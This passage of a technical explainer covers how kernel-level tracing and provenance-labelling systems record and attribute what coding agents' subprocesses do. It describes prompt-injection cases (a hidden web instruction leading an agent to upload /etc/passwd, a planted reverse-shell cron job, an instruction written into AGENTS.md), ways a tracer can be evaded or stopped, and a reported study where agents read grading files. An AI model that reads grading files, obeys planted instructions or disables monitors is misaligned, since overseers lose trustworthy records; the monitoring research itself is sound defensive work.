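  3.902   4210   fork      child 4230
  3.903   4230   exec      python3 run_tests.py --workers 4
  4.350   4230   fork      child 4231   (then 4232, 4233 and 4234)
  4.362   4231   open      tests/test_refund.py, for reading
   ...
 41.700   4231   exit      code 0
 41.850   4230   exit      code 0
```

The span for this call had one duration and one `success` value. In the kernel trace, the second `connect` shows that the file server redirected curl to another machine, but gives only that machine's IP address, not its name. If the tests had failed, the exit event for process 4230 would have contained a nonzero code, even though the script would have ignored it and the span would still have recorded a success.

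In this example, the test runner creates the four workers with fork alone, so they never call exec. A tracer that records only exec, the method Hong used to count program starts, would miss all of them.

### From events to a process tree

To build the tree, the reader keeps a table with one entry per process. On a fork event, it adds an entry for the child and records the parent. On an exec event, it changes the program's name in the existing entry, since the PID stays the same. It records file and network events under the PID of the process that caused them. On an exit event, it marks the entry as finished but doesn't delete it.

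The table keeps entries for processes that have exited, so the database from action C stays below `pg_ctl` and the script even after the kernel reparents it. Each entry needs both a PID and a start time to identify its process, because the kernel reuses PIDs.

In practice, a tracer's table of processes can have gaps. In *Minding the Gap*, Kimm, Mishra and Sekar ran basic file and process operations on a machine that was already in use. Their tracer couldn't identify 75 of the 190 processes, mainly because those had started before the tracer. An operator who starts tracing in the middle of an agent session would have the same trouble with any server the agent had already launched. Kimm and colleagues filled all 75 gaps by looking the processes up in `/proc`, where Linux publishes details of running processes, but this lookup fails for a process that has already exited.

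Records can also arrive in the wrong order. In the same test, 1,560 of about 52,000 did. `clone`, the system call behind most forks, returns in both the parent and the child. If the two run on different processor cores, the child may open a file before the tracer has recorded the parent's side of the call. A simple program for building the process tree would then attribute the file to an unknown process. Kimm and colleagues number the events inside the kernel and add a child to the tree only after matching the parent's and child's records of the call. Linux also has a separate fork event, `sched_process_fork`, which occurs before the child can run. A filter that adds the child to its list of processes at that point shouldn't miss the child's first actions.

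The process tree doesn't show where a program's output went. In `pytest tests/ifds | tail -5`, the shell starts both programs, so they appear side by side. A pipe connects them, and to record that connection a tracer has to follow file descriptors as programs copy and close them. Tracers often fail to do this correctly. In a public dataset recorded with the Linux audit system, Kimm and colleagues found more than 2.5 million pipes with no recorded reads or writes.

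### Attempts, results and swapped file names

A tracer attached at the start of a system call can record the arguments but not the result, so a refused attempt to open a password file looks the same as a successful one. Houssel and colleagues therefore had most of their test programs record both the start and the end of each call, which roughly doubled the work per event.

Failed system calls can be worth keeping in a kernel trace. If a program tries to open a file that bubblewrap has hidden, the trace would then include the path it tried, and the attempt may otherwise leave no record.

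The result of a call is less informative for connections, because curl normally doesn't wait for `connect` to finish. The call returns an "in progress" error even if the connection succeeds a moment later, so a tracer that discards every failed call would lose action B.

A malicious program can also exploit the delay between the tracer recording a call and the kernel acting on it. When a program asks to open a file, it gives the kernel the location of the file's name in the program's own memory. After the tracer reads a harmless name there, another thread can replace it before the kernel reads it. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one such memory location, though only 96 of those refer to files and 8 to network addresses.

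Tracers can avoid this by attaching to the kernel's security checks, known as LSM hooks, which run after the kernel has made its own copy of the arguments. These hooks aren't available everywhere. Sekar and colleagues didn't use them because Ubuntu, among others, had disabled them for eBPF. An agent that merely makes mistakes is very unlikely to swap a file name at exactly the right moment, so this weakness matters mainly to operators who worry about hostile code.

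### Falco, Tracee and Tetragon

Few operators need to write their own tracer, because Falco, Tracee and Tetragon are open-source tools that can all use eBPF. All three were designed mainly to protect servers and containers.

| | Falco | Tracee | Tetragon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaches to | system calls | system calls, kernel functions, security checks and network events | program starts and exits by default; more through policies |
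| Filters | by rules, outside the kernel | in the kernel, for example by process, program, container or user | mostly in the kernel, for example by program, container or function argument |
| Produces | an alert when an event matches a rule | the selected events, and alerts for known attack patterns | the selected events, each with details of the process and its parent |

Falco is the least suited to reconstructing what an agent did. It normally reports only events that match a rule, so the 200 or so programs in the scikit-learn build would probably not appear in its output. An operator could add a rule that matches every program start, but Falco is designed to raise alerts rather than keep a full record.

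Tetragon is closer to what an investigator needs, because by default it records program starts and exits, which are enough to build a process tree. To add connections or file accesses, the operator writes a policy in YAML, a text format for configuration files, and Tetragon turns it into eBPF programs. Sekar and colleagues criticise Tetragon for repeating the parent's details and the command line in every event. The repetition makes the log large, but it also lets an analyst place an event in the tree when an earlier record is missing.

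Tracee comes with ready-made programs for many events, so its operator mostly chooses from a list. According to Houssel and colleagues, only Tracee and Tetragon, of the 13 systems they classified, record events from container orchestration software, which distributes containers across many machines. A developer running one agent on a laptop doesn't need those events.

### What tracing costs and how many events get lost

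The published overhead of kernel-level tracing ranges from under 1% to a factor of eight, and the workload explains much of the difference. Security researchers mostly use benchmarks that make system calls as fast as possible.

| Study | Workload | Tool | Cost | Events lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sekar and colleagues | one copy of a file benchmark | auditd | about 8 times slower | none |
| Sekar and colleagues | one script that keeps starting `echo` | auditd | about 5 times slower | none |
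| Houssel and colleagues | 50,000 starts of `echo` | SPADE, which reads from auditd | 13.4% more CPU time | over 90% |
| Houssel and colleagues | 50,000 HTTP connections | CamFlow, which needs a modified kernel | 55% more CPU time | about 95% |
| Houssel and colleagues | 50,000 files written | eAudit, which uses eBPF | 12% more CPU time | none |

A tracing tool may have low overhead only because it is dropping most of the events it should record. Sekar and colleagues therefore compared overhead only after slowing their benchmarks until each tool lost less than 10% of events.

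The auditd and SPADE rows come from different measurements, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, even though SPADE gets its events from auditd. Sekar and colleagues checked auditd's own log after trying every setting that affects speed, whereas Houssel and colleagues checked what SPADE recorded with its default settings. SPADE may have dropped events that auditd delivered.

Of the benchmarks in Sekar and colleagues' tests, compiling the Linux kernel most resembles a coding agent's work. It starts many programs, but each spends most of its time computing. Sysdig, a capture tool from the company behind Falco, lost almost no events on this benchmark, while Tracee and Tetragon lost a significant share. On the file benchmark, Sysdig lost about 60% of events and the other two about 90%. Sekar and colleagues add that the makers of Tracee and Tetragon may never have meant them to log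 everything, and an operator who selects only program starts and connections would leave them far fewer events to handle.

The same study also explains how a straightforward eBPF tracer comes to lose events. On a 12-core machine, putting one record into the ring buffer took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the reader took about 2.9. A tracer that does both for every system call spends 3.7 microseconds per call, so it can handle about 270,000 calls a second. One of the benchmarks made about 17 million. eAudit, the researchers' own tracer, collects 100 records on each core before passing them on together, and wakes the reader only once for every eight of these batches. The cost per call is then:

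```text
0.8 / 100  +  2.9 / 800  ≈  0.012 microseconds
```

With this design, eAudit lost nothing in any of the paper's benchmarks. The benchmarks took about 18% longer on average, or 5.8% longer without the three designed only to make as many system calls as possible.

When a tracer collects records in batches, an attacker who gains control of the machine can kill the tracer and destroy any records still in memory. eAudit therefore passes on records of program starts and privilege changes immediately, and keeps no record in a batch for longer than about 16 milliseconds. It gives forks the next highest priority, well above reads and writes. That ranking makes sense for agents too, because without a fork record it may be impossible to trace a process, and everything that process starts, back to the tool call, whereas a lost read removes only one line of the record.

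Filtering events early also reduces the CPU time that tracing uses. Houssel and colleagues ran the same workload in two containers and traced only one. Process tracing added 0.45% to CPU time when they attached an eBPF program directly to that container's control group, 0.85% when the program checked the group itself, and 1.66% when they sorted the events afterwards. Attaching the program this way requires Linux 6.0 or later. A harness that already gives each tool call its own control group could use the same method, although the study's three tests each covered only one kind of event.

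Storage can become the bigger problem. *TAPAS* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that graphs built from audit records grow by several gigabytes a day. One example, covering 75 minutes on one machine, contains 1,349 processes, 5,322 files and connections, and 15,181 events. The TAPAS system keeps the process tree and condenses everything attached to a process into a list of numbers, which reduces storage by a factor of up to 1,806. This works for detecting attacks, but an investigator can't recover the address that curl connected to from those numbers.

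### What a complete record would still leave out

Even a tracer that lost no events would show little of what programs sent. A kernel tracer can record that curl connected to port 443 and how many bytes it wrote, but, as under gVisor, the data is encrypted before the tracer can record it. One connection can also carry several requests, so counting connections doesn't give the number of downloads. In the Cowork case, a tracer inside the virtual machine could have shown which files the uploading program had opened, which is more than the proxy log showed, but not whose account received them.

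The events also don't record why the agent acted. A record that the agent wrote to `~/.bashrc` looks the same whether the developer asked for a new alias or a hidden instruction in a web page told the agent to change the file.

The filter misses the job that action D schedules. While the script is running, the tracer records the program that edits the crontab and the file it writes. At 02:00, cron starts `cleanup.sh`. Because cron isn't a descendant of the harness, neither cron nor the job is on the list of PIDs, and the tracer discards everything the job does. If the operator traces the whole machine instead, the job appears in the record in full, but as a child of cron.

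Some data also moves without the ordinary read and write calls, for example through memory-mapped files or io_uring. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists both as invisible to its eBPF tracer.

Loading this kind of eBPF program normally requires administrator rights on the machine whose kernel runs the agent's programs. A developer usually has these rights on a laptop but not on a hosted service, and an ordinary container doesn't provide them. An agent that has administrator rights can stop the tracer.

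The log also needs protection, because command-line arguments often contain secrets. If an agent runs curl with an access token in a header, the exec record includes the token. eAudit can also record environment variables, up to a limit, and many programs receive passwords through them. Claude Code leaves command text out of its traces by default, but that setting doesn't affect a kernel tracer.

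### macOS and Windows

Many developers run coding agents on a Mac or a Windows PC, where the Linux tools don't work directly. Apple's counterpart is Endpoint Security, a framework that sends a monitoring program events such as fork, exec, exit and file access. Each event includes the process's current and original parent PIDs. The original PID doesn't change when the parent exits, so it still links a database that a script left running to the program that started it.

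Endpoint Security doesn't report ordinary internet connections. For those, a developer has to use another Apple framework, Network Extension. A monitoring program also has to run as root, with a permission that Apple grants to its developer and access to the whole disk. Administrators who only want a log can use `eslogger`, which Apple has included since macOS 13:

```text
sudo eslogger fork exec exit
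```

Event Tracing for Windows (ETW) is a built-in system through which the Windows kernel and other components publish events. Kimm and colleagues describe it as low-overhead and expect their method of filling gaps from the kernel's current state to work on Windows too, but they tested it only on Linux.

Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, is easier to use. It records each new process in the Windows event log, along with the command lines of the process and its parent. It can also log new files and network connections, though connection logging is off by default. Sysmon gives every process a unique identifier, which is useful because Windows reuses PIDs and doesn't assign a new parent to a process whose parent has exited. The process keeps the old parent's PID, even if that PID now belongs to an unrelated program.

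Jobs that launchd or the Windows Task Scheduler starts later have the same problem as cron jobs, since the service is their parent. An agent that runs in WSL 2 or in a Linux container on a Mac is inside a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Endpoint Security and Sysmon on the host don't list the programs inside it, so the operator has to run a Linux tracer in the virtual machine.

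## How is a system event tied back to the model output that caused it?

In the kernel trace of `run_checks.sh`, process 4211 connects to 203.0.113.20 on port 443. In the harness's trace, a model response requests a Bash call and has a `tool_use_id`. The two records have no field in common, because the kernel event doesn't identify a tool call and the span doesn't include a PID. An investigator needs some other link to find out which model output led to the connection.

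AgentSight compares the two records to find entries that match. Two newer systems instead mark the agent's processes while they run, and the mark passes to the files and programs those processes touch.

### Reading model traffic at the encryption library

A harness usually exchanges text with a model over TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, so it passes its text to an encryption library before sending it. Zheng and colleagues' tool, AgentSight, attaches eBPF programs to two functions in that library: `SSL_write`, which receives text to encrypt, and `SSL_read`, which returns decrypted text. AgentSight copies the text at both points and reassembles responses that arrive in pieces. It captures the prompts and responses without changes to the harness, even if the harness's own tracing is off.

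This works only if AgentSight can find the two functions. Claude Code and Node.js programs have the encryption library built into their executables, so a tracer that watches the system's shared copy captures nothing from them. According to AgentSight's documentation, its `record` command finds the harness's executable automatically. The method doesn't work for Cursor, so AgentSight reads the session files that Cursor saves. It can also use agents' session files on macOS and Windows, or on Linux without administrator rights. Those files are the agent's own record of what it did, so they have the same gaps as a call-level trace.

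While AgentSight collects the model's text, other eBPF programs record program starts, file openings and connections by the harness and its descendants. An ordinary program outside the kernel then joins the two streams using three kinds of evidence:

- **Lineage:** the process that caused the event descends from the harness.
- **Time:** the event happened within a short window after a model response. The window is between 100 and 500 milliseconds long.
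- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in a model response also appears in the arguments of a later system call.

Suppose the response that requests `./run_checks.sh` arrives just before the script starts. The script starts curl after 5 milliseconds, and curl makes its second connection after 190 milliseconds. A 500-millisecond window includes both events, but a 100-millisecond window misses the second connection. The test runner starts after 3.9 seconds, outside both windows, though lineage still links it to the harness. The runner's command line, `python3 run_tests.py --workers 4`, also matches text from the model, but that text is from the earlier response in which the model wrote the script.

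The arguments therefore link curl to the response that wrote the script, while its timing links it to the response that ran the script. Both responses contributed, but Zheng and colleagues don't explain how AgentSight handles evidence that points to different responses, so their statement that the three signals "definitively establish causal relationships" is too strong.

Each kind of evidence can also fail on its own. If the developer takes ten seconds to approve a command, the time window closes before the command starts. A connection event contains a numeric address, which won't match the host name in the model's text. After a redirect, even the host name is different.

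AgentSight then turns the joined events into a log and sends it to a second model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. The second model returns an explanation and a confidence score. It can flag the upload of a password file as unrelated to compiling a program, which a fixed rule might miss, but it cannot independently check whether the events in the log belong together. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adds that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead both the agent and a model that judges its log.

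### AgentSight's overhead and its three cases

Zheng and colleagues measured how long Claude Code took to finish three tasks, with three runs per task with AgentSight and three without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

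The paper claims an overhead of less than 3%. The average was 2.9%, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. With so few runs, differences in the model's response time could explain much of the variation. The software's documentation gives the figure as "less than 3% CPU overhead", but the paper measured completion time, not CPU time.

To test whether AgentSight could detect an attack, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a C program. The agent followed the project's README to a web page with a hidden instruction, then read `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's user accounts, and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the attack from the first web request to the upload, and its correlation step merged 521 events into 37. The second model gave the result a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated task.

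The merging is useful because an investigator can read 37 entries in a few minutes. But Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of the 521 events AgentSight linked to the wrong response or failed to link. They also don't report running the same analysis on harmless builds, which would have shown how often the second model raises a false alarm.

In another case, an agent kept repeating a web search with incorrect arguments. AgentSight detected the loop from the model traffic, and a call-level trace would presumably have shown the same repetition. In the remaining case, which is more relevant to subprocesses, six Claude Code subagents worked on one repository. After correlation, AgentSight was left with 3,153 events, which showed that subagents had delayed one another by locking the same files.

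### Why lineage can't separate parallel calls

If two subagents each run the project's tests at the same time, the process tree looks like this:

```text
harness (4100)
├── bash (4310)
│   └── npm test
└── bash (4320)
    └── npm test
```

The tree keeps the two branches apart, so an investigator can tell which files each test run opened. But both branches lead back to process 4100, so the tree doesn't show which tool call started which branch. AgentSight's other evidence may not help either. The commands are identical, so their arguments match both requests. The time window also includes both branches if the two model responses arrived within the same half-second, or if one response requested both calls.

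Only the harness has the information that links each PID to a `tool_use_id`, because it started the process for that call. It could pass this on through `TRACEPARENT` or by giving each call its own control group. AgentCgroup, by Zheng and colleagues, already aligns control groups with tool calls, but does so to limit their memory and processor use. Zheng and colleagues don't say how many of the 3,153 events from the six subagents AgentSight assigned to the right subagent.

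### Agent-Warden's four rules

Agent-Warden, the system by Cui and colleagues, doesn't read model traffic. It gives each process and each regular file a yes-or-no mark, a simple form of provenance label, which means that the process or file is associated with the monitored agent. The harness has the mark from the start, and four rules spread it:

1. **From parent to child.** When a marked process forks, its child gets the mark. A process keeps the mark when it replaces its program with exec.
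2. **From process to file.** When a marked process writes to a file, Agent-Warden marks the file's inode, which is the kernel's record of the file and is separate from its name. Renaming the file doesn't remove the mark.
3. **From file to process.** When a process reads data from a marked file, the process gets the mark, regardless of who started it.
4. **From child to parent at exit.** When a marked process exits, its parent gets the mark.

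The rules apply only to operations that succeed. A refused attempt to read a marked file therefore changes nothing.

The last rule handles programs that do one small job and exit. Suppose an unmarked shell script runs `cat` to read a marked file. `cat` gets the mark, passes the text back to the script through a pipe and exits. Agent-Warden doesn't follow pipes, so it treats the parent as having received something from the child. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this can be wrong, because the parent may never use the child's output.

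They also write the rules as one formula:

```text
τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ ( τ(t) ⊗ C(t) )
```

Here `τ(t)` is a row with one entry for each process and file at time `t`. An entry is 1 if the process or file has the mark and 0 otherwise. `C(t)` is a table that describes the latest event with a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the destination. For a write, the source is the process and the destination is the file. For a read, they are reversed.

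Multiplying the row by the table (`⊗`) gives a new row. It has a 1 at the destination if the source had the mark, and zeros everywhere else. The symbol `∨` means "or", so the formula keeps every existing mark and adds the new one. For part of action D, the row would change like this:

```text
event                            agent's shell   cleanup.sh   cron's shell
start                                  1              0             0
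agent's shell writes the file          1              1             0
cron's shell reads the file            1              1             1
```

The order of events matters. If cron's shell had read the file before the agent wrote to it, the shell's entry would have stayed 0. The formula also never turns a 1 back into a 0, so the file remains marked even if the developer later replaces every line of `cleanup.sh` but keeps the same inode.

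Agent-Warden updates the mark on one process or file at each event, rather than calculating with large tables. It also sends a record of the connection to a program outside the kernel, which builds a graph. One version, Warden-Hash, stores marks in a table indexed by PID and has to delete entries so that a new process with a reused PID doesn't inherit an old mark. The other, Warden-Local, attaches each mark to the kernel's own record of the process or file, so the mark disappears when the kernel discards that record.

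### One workload, repeated 30 times

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden on a scripted task in which an agent started a shell script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A monitoring script that the agent hadn't started then read the renamed file with `cat` and wrote to its own log.

The researchers compared the result with a trace from Langfuse, a platform that records events reported by AI applications. The Langfuse trace covered the instrumented agent but nothing that the monitoring script did. Agent-Warden's graph connected the agent to the temporary file, then to the file's new name, to `cat`, and finally to the monitoring script. Cui and colleagues note that Langfuse can connect separate programs when each one passes on a shared trace context.

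Each of the two versions of Agent-Warden produced the expected graph in all 30 runs on an x86-64 machine and all 30 on an ARM64 machine, 120 runs in total. The researchers inspected each graph by hand. This is good evidence that the software follows its own rules, but those rules also defined the expected graph, so the test can't show how often the software marks a process unrelated to the agent.

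The test also covered only a short delay. A separate program read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work ended, whereas the nightly job in the example starts about twelve hours after its tool call.

The researchers measured overhead with a loop that started programs and read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times. Averaged over 90 rounds, the loop took 0.2% longer with Warden-Hash and 1.1% longer with Warden-Local on the x86-64 machine, though both figures are smaller than the variation between rounds. On the ARM64 machine, each version added 3.5%. The loop didn't call a model, so an agent that spends much of its time waiting for model responses would probably slow down less.

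### AgentLoupe's identifier for each prompt

Agent-Warden's mark shows that an agent was involved but not which model output was responsible. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a number instead of a yes-or-no mark. Like AgentSight, it reads model traffic at the encryption library. When it recognises a new, independent prompt, it creates a `chain_id`, a number higher than the last one.

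Suppose the developer's request to fix the tests gets the number 57:

1. AgentLoupe gives label 57 to the thread of the harness that sent the prompt. A thread is one of the strands of work that can run in parallel within a process.
2. When the harness starts a shell, the shell inherits label 57, and so do the programs that the shell starts.
3. When one of these programs writes a file, AgentLoupe stores label 57 with the file's inode.
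4. If another program later opens or executes that file, it gets label 57, even if it doesn't descend from the harness.
5. When a labelled program connects to another program or sends it data, AgentLoupe stores label 57 with the socket (the kernel's endpoint for the connection). A program that receives the data gets the label too.

Every event record includes the label, so the software outside the kernel only has to group records with the same label. It doesn't need a time window to match them. An investigator can go from a file access to the text of the prompt in one search.

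Recognising a prompt inside the kernel is hard because an eBPF program has only 512 bytes of stack for its working data. AgentLoupe therefore looks for keywords that appear near the start of OpenAI's and Anthropic's messages, and reassembles the full text outside the kernel. A harness with a different message format would presumably get no labels until someone added its keywords.

The label alone also doesn't show which tool call started a program, because a developer's prompt can lead to many tool calls. In one of the tests, a single chain covered five exchanges with the model.

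Parallel subagents could also cause mistakes. Suppose a harness sends one subagent's prompt as chain 57 and another's as chain 58, both from the same thread. When the harness starts a command for the first subagent, the thread may already have label 58, and the new process would inherit it. Bao and colleagues don't test this.

### The two case studies

In the first test, an agent installed a cron job and a script for a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's computer and lets the attacker run commands. Later, cron started the script. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries and used the script file to link the resulting connection to the chain in which the agent had written the script. A second model then rated the threat at level 5 with a confidence of 0.95.

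The other test involved a written instruction instead of a program. In one session, an agent added a line to `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions that coding agents read when they start. The line was an instruction to run a shell command, `echo hacked`, in response to an ordinary request. In a later session, an agent read the file and ran the command. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries in two chains and linked the chains through the file. Process lineage couldn't have linked them because no process connected the two sessions.

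Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would have missed both connections. That follows from AgentSight's design, but they apparently didn't run it on either case, because they list such a comparison as future work. They also call AgentLoupe's links "definitive" but admit elsewhere that nobody has measured how often its labels are wrong or missing, and two successful cases aren't enough to establish that.

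The researchers did run AgentSight in their overhead tests. They used tasks similar to those of Zheng and colleagues and averaged five runs.

| Task | No tracer | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label spreading | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a repository | 167.14 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Write code | 100.40 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compile source code | 23.00 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

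AgentSight's average overhead is again 2.9%, which supports the original claim, but the results for individual tasks differ. Writing code had the highest overhead in the earlier test, at 4.9%, and only 2.5% here. Differences of a few tenths of a percent are probably noise, because the overhead for compilation is negative and tracing can't save time.

Spreading the labels accounts for most of AgentLoupe's overhead. It added 7.8 percentage points of overhead to compilation, which starts many programs and opens many files, but only 2.8 points to repository understanding. For an agent that mostly builds and tests software, this overhead should be near the top of that range.

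### The nightly job in all three systems

The script adds action D's line to the job table with the `crontab` program. Going by each system's published rules, these links between the model's output and the 02:00 run would survive:

| Link | AgentSight | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output to `crontab` | yes, by lineage and possibly arguments | no, it has no model text | yes, but only to the prompt's chain |
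| `crontab` to the job table | yes, it can record the file opening | yes, it marks the file | yes, it labels the file |
| Job table to cron | no | yes, when cron reads the file | yes, when cron opens the file |
| cron to the shell at 02:00 | no | yes, by inheritance | yes, by inheritance |

AgentSight tracks only the harness's descendants, so it loses the job when cron takes over. Even if it recorded the whole machine, it couldn't match the job to the model's response using a window of milliseconds, because the job would start about twelve hours later. The path `/home/dev/shop/cleanup.sh` might still match text in an old response if AgentSight searched that far back, but this would show only that the name was the same. Someone else could have changed the file since.

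Agent-Warden's graph can connect the harness to the job at 02:00, but it doesn't contain the developer's request or the model's response. If the agent worked on several requests that afternoon, an investigator has to compare the time of the write with the harness's trace to tell which one caused it.

AgentLoupe can cover the whole path, and its reverse-shell test followed almost the same one. But the label has to last until the job runs at 02:00. Operators can set AgentLoupe's labels to expire after a given time, and a limit of eight hours, for example, would remove the label before then.

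Both systems that use marks could lose them if the machine restarted during the evening. Cui and colleagues state that Agent-Warden's file marks don't survive a reboot. Marks can also disappear earlier if the machine runs short of memory and the kernel drops its in-memory record of the file. They suggest storing the marks on disk with the files, which would add some overhead. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in tables in kernel memory, so a reboot should clear those too. In either case, the records the system saved in the afternoon remain, and an investigator can search them for `cleanup.sh` by hand.

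None of the three papers lists file deletion among the operations its system records, although a clean-up job mostly deletes files. If `cleanup.sh` uses `rm`, the two systems with marks should record that `rm` started, but if a Python program deletes the files itself, they may record only that Python ran.

### When one label marks five jobs

A mark that travels through cron can reach jobs that the agent didn't add. Suppose cron runs five jobs each night on the developer's machine, and the agent added only one of them. When cron reads the table that the agent changed, cron gets the mark. It then starts all five jobs, and each inherits the mark. Only one of the five marked jobs is the agent's, so the precision, the share of marks that are correct, is 20%.

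These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why it isn't enough to test whether a system finds the agent's job. The system in this example would pass that test. Bao and colleagues don't report whether cron ran other jobs during their test or, if it did, which labels those jobs had.

AgentLoupe has several guards against labels that spread too far, but most of them were designed for other situations:

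- **A new prompt gets a new label.** This keeps an agent session from staying in an old chain after it reads a file such as `AGENTS.md`. cron never sends a prompt, so it keeps the label it has.
- **An older label can't replace a newer one.** The four unrelated jobs have no labels of their own, so there is nothing to compare.
- **Labels from different sessions can't mix.** Only one session is involved here.
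- **Labels can expire.** A limit short enough to protect the other jobs could also remove the label from the agent's job.
- **Operators can set up blacklists.** If a blacklist can stop cron from taking labels, this may solve the problem.

With cron on such a blacklist, the agent's job would still get a label when the shell executed `cleanup.sh`, because the agent wrote that file. The other four jobs would get no label, and precision would rise to 100%. But if the agent had put a command such as `rm -r /home/dev/shop/tmp` directly in the job table, the blacklist would hide that job completely, because it wouldn't use a file the agent wrote.

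The guard against older labels can also put an event in the wrong chain. Suppose the developer makes another request later that afternoon, with label 63, and the agent adds another cron job. cron reads the table again and takes label 63. At 02:00 the shell for `cleanup.sh` inherits 63 from cron, and the guard stops it from taking label 57 from the script. AgentLoupe records the rejected transfer, so an investigator can still find the connection to chain 57, but grouping events by label would put the job under the wrong request.

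Agent-Warden has no comparable guards, and its exit rule adds more ways for the mark to spread to processes the agent didn't start. When the database from action C stops after three hours, its parent is normally PID 1. Taken literally, the rule would mark PID 1, and every service that PID 1 started later would inherit the mark. Cui and colleagues mention that an exiting process can have the wrong parent for this reason, but they don't discuss what happens to later services. Similarly, if the harness exits and its mark passes to the shell that started it, every command the developer later types in that terminal would count as the agent's.

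Marks can also spread when a program reads a marked file. If a nightly backup program copies one file written by the agent, both the program and the archive it writes get the mark. The archive does contain the agent's work, but the backup would have run without the agent.

An operator can avoid much of this confusion by giving each agent run its own virtual machine. Bühler and colleagues do this in AgentSpy, which records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and the programs it executes. AgentSpy summarises the commands, files and hosts for the whole run but doesn't link them to individual model outputs.

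Some questions can be answered without knowing which model response caused an event. For example, the researchers ran Codex three times on each of 77 tasks. Among the tasks on which all three runs passed the tests, they found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, and in 7% the agent had read the files used for grading. But AgentSpy stops recording when the run ends, so a job scheduled for 02:00 would normally not appear in its record.

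## How can the records be combined, and how far can each be trusted?

The table compares five kinds of record for the four actions in `run_checks.sh`. Each cell shows whether the action appears in the record and, in brackets, what the record links it to. The sandbox column is for a container with a logging proxy and a control group for each tool call. Row D covers the job's run at 02:00, not the call that scheduled it.

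| Action | Framework spans | Propagated trace context | Sandbox records | Kernel events filtered by lineage | Kernel events with provenance labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, test run | no, only the call as a whole | if the runner has tracing code (tool call) | only with gVisor's monitoring (container) | yes (harness) | yes (prompt) |
| B, download | no | no | host and time (conversation) | yes (harness) | only in AgentLoupe (prompt) |
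| C, database | no | no | yes, while it runs (tool call) | yes (harness) | yes (prompt) |
| D, nightly job | no | if the clean-up program has tracing code (nothing) | only its connections (nothing) | no | if the label lasts until 02:00 (prompt) |

A kernel tracer collects more detail than the other methods, but with a lineage filter it misses the nightly job, because cron isn't a descendant of the harness. A list of scheduled jobs would at least show that the job exists.

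The control group links the database to a specific call more exactly than the process tree does, because the harness created the group for one call, while the tree leads back to a harness that may have made dozens. The second column has a "no" for curl and PostgreSQL because neither normally creates spans.

The prompt links in the last column come from AgentLoupe. Agent-Warden's mark shows only that an agent was involved, and Agent-Warden doesn't record network events, so it would miss the download.

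### A combined procedure

No column links all four actions to a tool call, but an operator on Linux could get close by combining several methods:

1. Before each call, give the call an identifier and create a control group for it.
2. During the call, log program starts, exits and connections, and send the log somewhere the agent can't change it.
3. When the call returns, list the processes still in its group.
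4. At the start and end of the session, list the scheduled jobs, services and hooks, and compare the two lists.
5. Attach the results to the call's span, or to new spans that refer to it.

AgentCgroup, the resource controller by Zheng and colleagues, already does much of step 1 without changes to the harness. It puts a wrapper in front of Bash that intercepts each `bash -c` command, creates a control group named with a PID and a timestamp, and moves the command into it. When the command exits, the wrapper records its peak memory and duration and removes the group.

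The wrapper would need two changes to serve as a recorder. It doesn't have the `tool_use_id`, but if Claude Code's tracing is on, it could save `TRACEPARENT`, which identifies the call's execution span, along with the group's name. It would also have to keep the group for as long as the database runs, though Linux already prevents a group from being removed while it contains running processes.

In step 2, the tracer can save the control group's ID with every event. This distinguishes two identical `npm test` commands running at the same time, which lineage, timing and arguments may not.

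Matching the tracer's events with the proxy's log takes more care, because when curl uses a proxy, its `connect` event contains the proxy's address instead of the file server's. The proxy's log contains the server's name and, in Codex's format, the client's address and port. If the tracer also records curl's local port, an analyst can match the two entries. This fails if a bridge process connects the sandbox to the proxy, because the proxy then logs the bridge's port instead of curl's.

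For step 3, the harness reads `cgroup.procs`. The list needs cleaning up because, according to the Linux kernel documentation, it is unordered and can contain the same PID twice. Processes can also start or exit during the read, so the harness could freeze the whole group for a few milliseconds while it reads the list. It should save each process's start time along with its PID. If nobody needs the surviving processes, writing to the group's `cgroup.kill` file ends them all, including any that are forking at that moment.

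Step 4 can start with a few ordinary commands:

```text
crontab -l
systemctl list-timers --all
systemctl list-units --type=service
docker ps
sha256sum .git/hooks/* ~/.bashrc
```

The last command prints each file's checksum, which changes if the file's content does. This list is far from complete, omitting other users' cron tables, services that belong to a single user, and hooks that git has been configured to read from another folder. It also misses a job that the agent added and removed within the session. AgentSight, Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe don't include a comparison like this, and the comparison has no published error rate.

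The comparison shows that the crontab changed during the session, but not who changed it. The log from step 2 can fill that in, because it shows the `crontab` program running in one call's control group. After step 5, the record of the call might look like this:

```text
call-17   ./run_checks.sh   14:03:11 to 14:03:53   exit code 0
  programs        curl, run_tests.py with 4 workers, pg_ctl, postgres, crontab
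  connections     curl to files.example.com, then to a second host
  still running   postgres, PID 4220, port 5432
  new job         0 2 * * * /home/dev/shop/cleanup.sh
```

### Showing late activity in a trace

The harness can add the list of surviving processes to the call's span if it makes the list before closing the span. Anything recorded later needs its own span, because OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* forbids changing a span's name, attributes, events or status after the span has ended.

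An ended span can still have children, however. Ending a span has no effect on its child spans, which may still be running, and OpenTelemetry requires that an ended span can still serve as a parent. The database can therefore have a three-hour span below a tool call that took 42 seconds:

```text
trace 0af7…319c                       20 November
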